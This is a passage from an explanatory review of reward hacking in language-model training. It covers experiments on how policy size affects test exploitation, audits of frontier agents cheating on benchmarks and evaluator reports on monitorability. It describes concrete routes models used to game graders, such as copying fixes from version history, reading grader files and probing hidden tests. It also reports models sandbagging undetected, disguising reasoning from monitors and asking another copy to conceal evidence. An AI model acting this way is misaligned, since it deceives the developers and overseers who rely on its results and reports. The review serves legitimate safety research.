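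Under the flawed reward alone, the smaller model hacked the reward in one Qwen2.5 family and the larger model did in the other. After the fine-tuning, size seems to matter more. The two models that hacked heavily both had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and at their peak they hacked the reward in 80 to 90 per cent of answers. But the Llama model of the same size did not, and size wasn't the only difference within each family. Khalifa and colleagues updated all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the larger ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect automatic checks, also counts two of the six models as hackers.

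A second experiment suggests that the small models lacked the tendency to hack more than the ability. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent cheated. Llama 3.2 went on to hack about 80 per cent of the time at all three levels, and the share of cheating examples affected only how soon it reached that rate. The 5 per cent set contained only 100 cheating examples, while the larger set, with which the model hardly hacked, contained about 190, so the concentration of bad examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

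When hacking began, the true reward stopped rising in the two models that hacked without any fine-tuning, and it fell in the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models that needed the fine-tuning first. A developer would find hacking harder to spot in the first group, because a policy that has stalled looks much like one that has learned all it can.

### Runs in which little hacking appeared

The non-profit research group EleutherAI found it surprisingly hard to get models to hack at all. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with a checker that the exploit defeats. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular string as a comment, and others are hard even for good open models. The problem descriptions contain hints from which a policy could in principle work out the exploit.

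EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of the training recipe. The policies learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the answers that caused this gap were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

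The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and OpenAI's 20-billion GPT-OSS model each found about 35 per cent of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen3 in under 5 per cent, so the smaller model was far more likely to hack without being asked, despite similar ability. A 4-billion Qwen3 model lacked the ability to find many of the exploits even when asked.

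These results conflict less with other studies than they appear to. Wong and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy learned to cheat in every run without a monitor, but it only had to redefine one test function. EleutherAI's exploits were more varied and many were harder to find, so a policy that discovered one learned little that would earn reward on the next problem. The size at which hacking appears probably depends as much on the exploit as on the policy.

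### Ability, tendency and speed

| Study | Ability to find an exploit | Tendency to use it | Speed of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Mixed with the other two | Mixed with the other two | Varied training time, but counted it as capability |
| Beigi and colleagues | Partly, through questions about finished hacks | Partly, by changing the reward | Tracked closely in the 14-billion model |
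| Khalifa and colleagues | Not measured separately | Yes, by changing the share of cheating examples | Yes, but with different training methods for small and large models |
| EleutherAI | Yes, by asking for hacks | Yes, by not asking | Only roughly |

The evidence that size matters is strongest for a policy's ability to exploit a flawed test. The 1.5-billion model in Beigi's runs and the 4-billion model in EleutherAI's tests both did badly where larger models did well, and general coding skill presumably helps a policy find holes in a test. The tendency to exploit those holes seems to depend on the model family and its earlier training. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 differed fivefold in this tendency at similar ability, and Llama 3.1 did not cheat in a game where a smaller Qwen model did.

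A larger policy can also hack less, because it has more honest ways to earn reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained policies of 3 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems where they could rewrite the test function. The policies tried to do so in many of their first answers, but mostly failed because they wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. Both then went back to solving problems honestly for about 15 steps, earned little, and returned to rewriting tests, this time with tests that only printed a message.

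On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter policy kept earning reward from correct answers and never returned to hacking. The 3-billion-parameter Llama policy solved fewer problems and did return to it. To test whether a shortage of reward from correct answers was the cause, Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both policies returned to hacking, which fits the headroom account.

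None of these experiments isolates the effect of policy size on how quickly a model learns to hack. Beigi and colleagues gave all their models the same training budget, so the 1.5-billion-parameter policy may still have been learning to hack when the run ended. This matters to developers because a policy that learns to hack slowly, unlike one that can't learn to, becomes a problem in a longer run.

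### Extrapolating from small policies

Developers would like to test a flawed reward on a small, cheap policy and predict how a large one will behave when trained on it. Pan and colleagues argue that thresholds make this unsafe, because the trend below a threshold doesn't show how policies will behave above it.

A threshold can appear without a sudden change in ability. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step for 200 steps, or 51,200 in all, and each answer has a small chance p of containing a working exploit. If training didn't change p before the first success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)^51,200.

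| Chance that one answer contains the exploit | Chance that the run ever produces it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

Once a model writes the exploit and earns reward for it, the exploit may come to dominate its outputs. Two small models with a one in ten million and a one in a million chance of writing the exploit on each attempt would both look safe in almost every training run. A model a hundred times likelier than the second to write it would find it in nearly every run, so the hack rate would jump even though ability rose smoothly.

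*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts hacking in a larger policy from runs of a smaller one. Its simulator tracks, for each training problem, how likely the policy is to write a correct answer, a hack or something else. Deng and colleagues used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to fit how a rewarded answer to one problem changes those chances on all the others. They then used the simulator to predict when at least half of a 4-billion-parameter policy's answers would be hacks, under eight training recipes that were not used to fit it.

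The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average. Estimates from five real runs of the larger policy were off by 23.5 per cent, because repeated runs vary so much. For one recipe with a lower learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never took over and the onset defaulted to the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error was still only about 13 per cent.

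The simulator used the small policy to model how hacking spreads, but took the starting chances of hacking from the larger 4-billion-parameter policy, using 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. Deng and colleagues also found that a policy with a higher starting hack rate can take longer to reach onset, so measuring that rate alone isn't enough to predict onset. An exploit too rare to appear in that sample, or one that the small policy never used, would be much harder to predict. The method therefore suits loopholes that policies of both sizes can already use, while Pan's warning concerns those that only the larger policy can use.

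Thresholds may matter less when the judge is a model. A flawed test usually has a few specific holes, whereas Wang's judges accepted ordinary wrong solutions, which even small policies write all the time. Drift can then begin without the policy having to discover a hole. That may be why policy size made so little difference in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues. But Wang acknowledges that his two policy sizes can't rule out a threshold like Pan's. Mahmoud's three, which stop at 32 billion parameters, can't rule one out at frontier scale. A larger policy might still find something that no smaller policy writes, and a judge that had held up until then could suddenly fail.

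## Cheating rates in released frontier models

Public evidence on frontier models comes mostly from tests of the finished products. These tests can measure how often a model passes in a way the designers didn't intend, but how training produced this behavior has to be inferred. Most of the evaluators are programs that check an agent's work, so the results are more relevant to flawed tests than to model judges.

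Cheating rates are also hard to compare across releases because several things change at once. A developer may alter the training method, add safeguards or train the new model specifically not to cheat. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model, required stronger safeguards during development. The tests may also offer fewer shortcuts than before. Any of these changes can shift the cheating rate independently of capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, adds that well-known cases of frontier models gaming their tests are examples from particular tasks and "not prevalence estimates".

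*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a short guide to recent sources. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic and campaigns for an international halt to its development. Rogero concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but he calls the evidence on how often they cheat mixed. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On the test suite ImpossibleBench, more capable models also cheated more, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

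### A rise across releases, then a sharp fall

Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, examined 3,810 passing attempts by Anthropic and OpenAI models to see whether each pass was earned (*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, 2026). The attempts came from five benchmarks for agents, which are models that work through a task using tools such as a command line.

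In this study, a pass is unearned if it doesn't reflect the ability that the task should measure. A violation is an unearned pass with evidence of a concrete way round the test, a knowing decision to use it, and a connection to the grade. A program first scanned each attempt for warning signs. A language model then gave a verdict, a second model challenged it, and a third settled disagreements. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts by hand, which is a small check for a study of this size. They disagreed about whether the pass was earned in five attempts, and the automated verdicts matched all 31 cases in which their full labels agreed.

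The table gives the share of passed tasks that contained a violation. Each row covers only tasks that the compared models had passed, with small exceptions for the latest models.

| Benchmark | Company | Earlier model | Next model | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 Codex: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
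| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 1.5% | Fable 5: 1.5% | Fable 5.1: 3.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 1.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| SWE Atlas TW | Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 4.0% | Fable 5: 10.0% | Fable 5.1: 2.0% |
| SWE Atlas TW | OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 4.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| MCP Atlas | Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 0% | Fable 5: 0% | Fable 5.1: 0.3% |
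| MCP Atlas | OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 0.5% | GPT-5.5: 3.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Anthropic | – | Fable 5: 9.5% | Fable 5.1: 9.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam | OpenAI | – | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 4.2% |

Nearly all of the change in cheating is on SWE-bench Pro, a set of repair tasks on real open-source software. Each project's developers had already written the fix, and in some test environments it was still in the version history, where an agent could look it up. Across all five benchmarks, violations of this type fell from 33 with Fable 5 to 7 with Fable 5.1, and from 84 with Sol to 1 with Astra. Counts on the other benchmarks are very small, and Fable 5.1's apparent doubling on Terminal-Bench is an increase from one task to two.

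Luo and colleagues don't credit the fall in cheating rates to better alignment, because some of it may come from a changed setup. They kept each test environment as they found it, and an agent can copy a fix from the version history only if the environment includes that history. They likewise treat the rise as a description of these releases, not a fixed property of any model.

Differences in the number of attempts may also have exaggerated some of the changes, because a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt contains one. On SWE Atlas TW, Fable 5 and Sol had three attempts at each task while their successors had one, so the older models had more chances to produce a violation. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 had three attempts and Fable 5 only one, which would make Anthropic's rise look smaller.

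The fall could also be an artefact of which tasks are counted. A model that stops cheating often fails the task instead, and the task then drops out of the calculation. Luo and colleagues checked this on the 36 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Fable 5.1 had passed. Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of them (67 per cent), so the missing tasks account for only about 7 points of the fall.

Their counts also show that a model's headline score can fall while its legitimate passes rise. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks and Fable 5.1 passed only 36, but 39 of Fable 5's passes contained violations. That leaves 13 legitimate passes for Fable 5, compared with 32 for Fable 5.1. On a different sample of 104 tasks, OpenAI's Sol had 31 legitimate passes and Astra had 92. If the environments were comparable, both companies' newer models were much better at solving the tasks legitimately.

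The strict definition of a violation makes the rise in OpenAI's cheating rate look steeper than it was. GPT-5.1 Codex had violations on only 2 per cent of its tasks, but another 28 per cent of its passes were unearned, with too little evidence of deliberate cheating to count as violations. Counting both kinds, the share of unearned passes rose from 30 per cent to 70 per cent with Sol, then fell to 4 per cent with Astra.

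### Capability and training method pull apart

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found that stronger models do better on a different measure of reward hacking. (This is not the Zhao of *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*.) Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the hidden tests would do both in one query. The measure is

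gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

An agent that passes 95 per cent of the visible tests and 60 per cent of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points. Zhao and colleagues argue that an honest program would have no gap, because the specification already requires everything in the hidden tests.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was larger. Even the strongest models had some gap. This supports the idea that a more capable policy has more honest ways to earn its reward, as the 4-billion-parameter policy did in Wu and Tang's experiment. But the gap reflects ordinary failure as well as cheating. At one extreme, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together,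 which a weak programmer could do without trying to cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examines what post-training contributes by comparing two 671-billion-parameter models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 learned mostly from examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning from the base model. V3 cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5), so the intervals don't overlap. The gap was similar in all four families of task.

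The tasks in Thaman's benchmark resemble office and engineering work, such as searching a large log for errors or training a small prediction model. An agent can do them honestly, but it can also take shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a folder of the grader's files and copied the answers, which took two steps instead of about eight.

Thaman calls the DeepSeek comparison observational because the two models' later training differs in every respect, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. It is still some of the best evidence that training can raise cheating when model size stays the same. R1-Zero's cheating rate was about 23 times the other model's, though its task success rate was barely higher (81 per cent against 78). The comparison can't show whether R1-Zero learned specifically to fool its graders or just became more willing to take any shortcut to an answer.

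Capability doesn't predict the ranking of the other models very well either:

| Model | Cheating | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 79.5% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 86.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 87.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 88.5% |

OpenAI's models cheated more as they improved, while Anthropic's newer models cheated less. Opus 4.5 and o3 had nearly the same success rate, but Opus 4.5's cheating rate was 0 per cent and o3's was 11.8 per cent. Thaman suggests that the difference lies in how much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning rather than a broader mix that includes safety. He acknowledges that capability and training data could also play a part.

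### Harder tasks bring out more cheating

Thaman also made a harder version of each task, with larger files, tighter time limits and extra hidden checks, while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 went from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, although neither rise is significant on its own. The typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard ones, so cheating saved more effort on the hard tasks.

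In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat so that they wouldn't have to judge what counted as cheating. They gave models word games, puzzles and negotiations to play, along with a small file system. In some games a hidden file contained the answer, and in others the game's code had a visible bug. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or write text into what the opponent would see next. A program recorded every use of these opportunities, so they didn't need a model to interpret the behaviour.

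Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of three games, and in most of them, most models cheated more often as the difficulty rose. An explicit ban on cheating made it less common but didn't eliminate it. The researchers also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Its weights didn't change between games, but success still reinforced the shortcut, much as training would.

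Across 12 models and 21 games, the average model cheated in 17.2 per cent of its three-game runs. The rates ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and had no obvious connection with skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the most games without cheating and Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, won the fewest, yet they cheated about equally often (9.5 and 9.0 per cent). How often a model took one type of opportunity to cheat didn't predict how often it took another. For example, o3 read the hidden answer in 29 per cent of its runs but never read its opponent's instructions.

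*SpecBench* shows a related effect with task length. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test pass rates grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs below 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. However, size explains only about a fifth of the variation, and long programs may be harder to get right.

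These results agree with Lyu and Wong's training experiments, which found more exploitation on harder problems. They also suggest that a released model that rarely cheats on today's benchmarks may cheat more often when its developer moves on to tasks near the limit of its ability, where a training loop can improve it most.

### Rate, severity and opportunity

Stronger models can leave smaller gaps in *SpecBench* and still commit more violations on SWE-bench Pro, because the two measures answer different questions. The rate is how often a model cheats. Severity is how far its work falls short, or how serious the means were. Opportunity is how many shortcuts the test leaves open. Even the rate depends on what one divides by, as this invented example of 100 tasks shows:

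| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves honestly | 30 | 80 |
| Passes by cheating | 10 | 15 |
| Cheating as a share of all passes | 25% | 16% |
| Cheating as a share of tasks it can't solve honestly | 14% | 75% |

The newer model cheats less by Luo and colleagues' measure, but when it gets stuck, it is five times as likely to cheat. An audit of passes alone couldn't show this because it leaves out the failures.

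Here is how the four studies differ on these points.

| Study | What it measures | Opportunity to cheat | Result for capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Share of passed tasks with a violation | Whatever the recorded environments happened to allow | Rate rose, then fell in the latest releases |
| Zhao and colleagues | Points lost between visible and hidden tests | The same visible tests for every model | Smaller gaps in stronger models |
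| Thaman | Share of evaluations with an exploit | The same shortcuts for every model | No steady pattern; more cheating with reinforcement learning |
| Roth and colleagues | Share of runs that use a planted opening | Planted by design | No steady pattern |

Opportunity is the easiest of the three to change. Thaman blocked access to the grader's files, randomised some intermediate results and checked each step more strictly, which cut the average cheating rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The success rate hardly changed (83.2 per cent before and 82.8 after), so most of the cheating was unnecessary.

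But closing one route to cheating can leave another open. Luo and colleagues repaired one SWE-bench Pro task by removing the version history, and the old exploit failed when replayed. In one of seven new attempts, however, the agent read a copy of the withheld test elsewhere in the environment. A leftover route like this would matter more in a training loop, because the update would make the policy more likely to use it.

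Cheating can become more severe even as its rate falls. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI hosting site Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given, according to Rogero. Such an attack might count as one violation among hundreds of clean runs, so an average would hide its severity.

### When fewer detected violations could be bad news

How a test treats cheating can greatly change a capability estimate. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

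| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of the three measures robust. A training loop would receive the third row's score if its reward came from the same tests and nobody noticed the cheating. The first row is closer to a reference measure, so the gap between the two rows gives a snapshot of how misleading such a reward could be for a policy of this ability. METR warns, however, that prompts and task wording can also affect the amount of cheating. In the GPT-5.6 system card, a safety document that accompanies the release, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", according to R&D World.

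METR nonetheless found Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassuring, because a company that can detect and report cheating would probably detect worse behavior too. A sharp drop in misconduct in later models would be worrying, since training might have taught them to avoid detection instead of teaching them to behave. METR thinks this is especially plausible because, in some incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. An ordinary pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post, but says the review didn't change its conclusions.

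Astra came out ten weeks later and had almost no violations in Luo's data. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell what a model is doing from the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI called the decline serious, but said that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

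The worst findings about Astra came mostly from tests in which researchers told it to evade its monitors. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that in these tests Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected, and could sometimes carry out simulated sabotage unnoticed. In OpenAI's broader tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

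Hidden reasoning alone is unlikely to explain Astra's cheating rate of zero on SWE-bench Pro. Luo's scan looks at what the agent did, and a search through the version history leaves a visible command whatever the agent wrote beforehand. If Astra had kept cheating but stopped explaining itself, the judges would have lacked evidence of intent and classed those cases as unearned passes without a violation, a category that held four of Astra's 96 passes. Astra could still have cheated in a subtler way that neither the scan nor the judges recognise.

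### What developers disclose about their graders

Public accounts contain only partial information about the graders that frontier developers use in training. For self-training loops, the most useful facts would be whether the graders are programs or models, which generation of model does the judging, and whether the grader reads the policy's reasoning.

There is clear evidence that developers train agents on programmatic checks and that the agents look for ways round them. Luo and colleagues cite a DeepSeek report that agents in production training sought answers through unintended paths in their environments. DeepSeek responded by restricting access to files and the network. Xiaomi, which develops the MiMo models, uses a separate "hack agent" to search its training environments for leaks before the policy trains there. Rogero reports that agents trained by Alibaba's Qwen team tried other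 commands after the team blocked some GitHub actions. The team has also penalised suspicious activity patterns during training, which reduced cheating but didn't end it.

Model judges also supply rewards, and one case at OpenAI closely resembles the drift in the experiments. According to Rogero's account of OpenAI's own post, the company built a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, and that model scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more often, OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, and several versions ended up fixated on goblins. The judge's quirk passed from one generation of policy to the next through training data, even though the policy never became the judge. This quirk was harmless and easy to spot, but one that made answers more persuasive would have been harmful and hard to spot.

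In a third case, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, fine-tuned o3 with different assumptions about what users, developers and the grader wanted, then tested whose wishes it followed when these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. This comes closer to measuring training pressure than any cheating rate in a finished model does, but it covers one model and concerns the policy's tendency to please a grader more than its skill at deceiving one.

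METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, so the model has less reason to conceal its intentions. Rogero cites experiments by Baker and others showing that when a monitor of the written reasoning feeds into the reward, models can learn to disguise that reasoning while still cheating. METR's statement covers only OpenAI and leaves open whether a grader may read the reasoning for other purposes, such as checking the steps of a proof.

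None of these accounts gives the capability gap between judge and policy. They omit how large OpenAI's personality judge was compared with the models it trained, and whether it came from the same generation. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to judge new models with the previous generation, but these accounts don't confirm that they do. The accounts also leave out what share of the reward comes from models rather than programs, how often a judge changes during a run, and how its false-positive rate changes as the policy improves.

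METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes ways for developers to share more evidence about their internal work. One part covers whether training may suppress signs of worse misalignment. Answering that would require much of the missing information about graders, because a grader that penalises visible misconduct could teach a policy either to stop the misconduct or to hide it.
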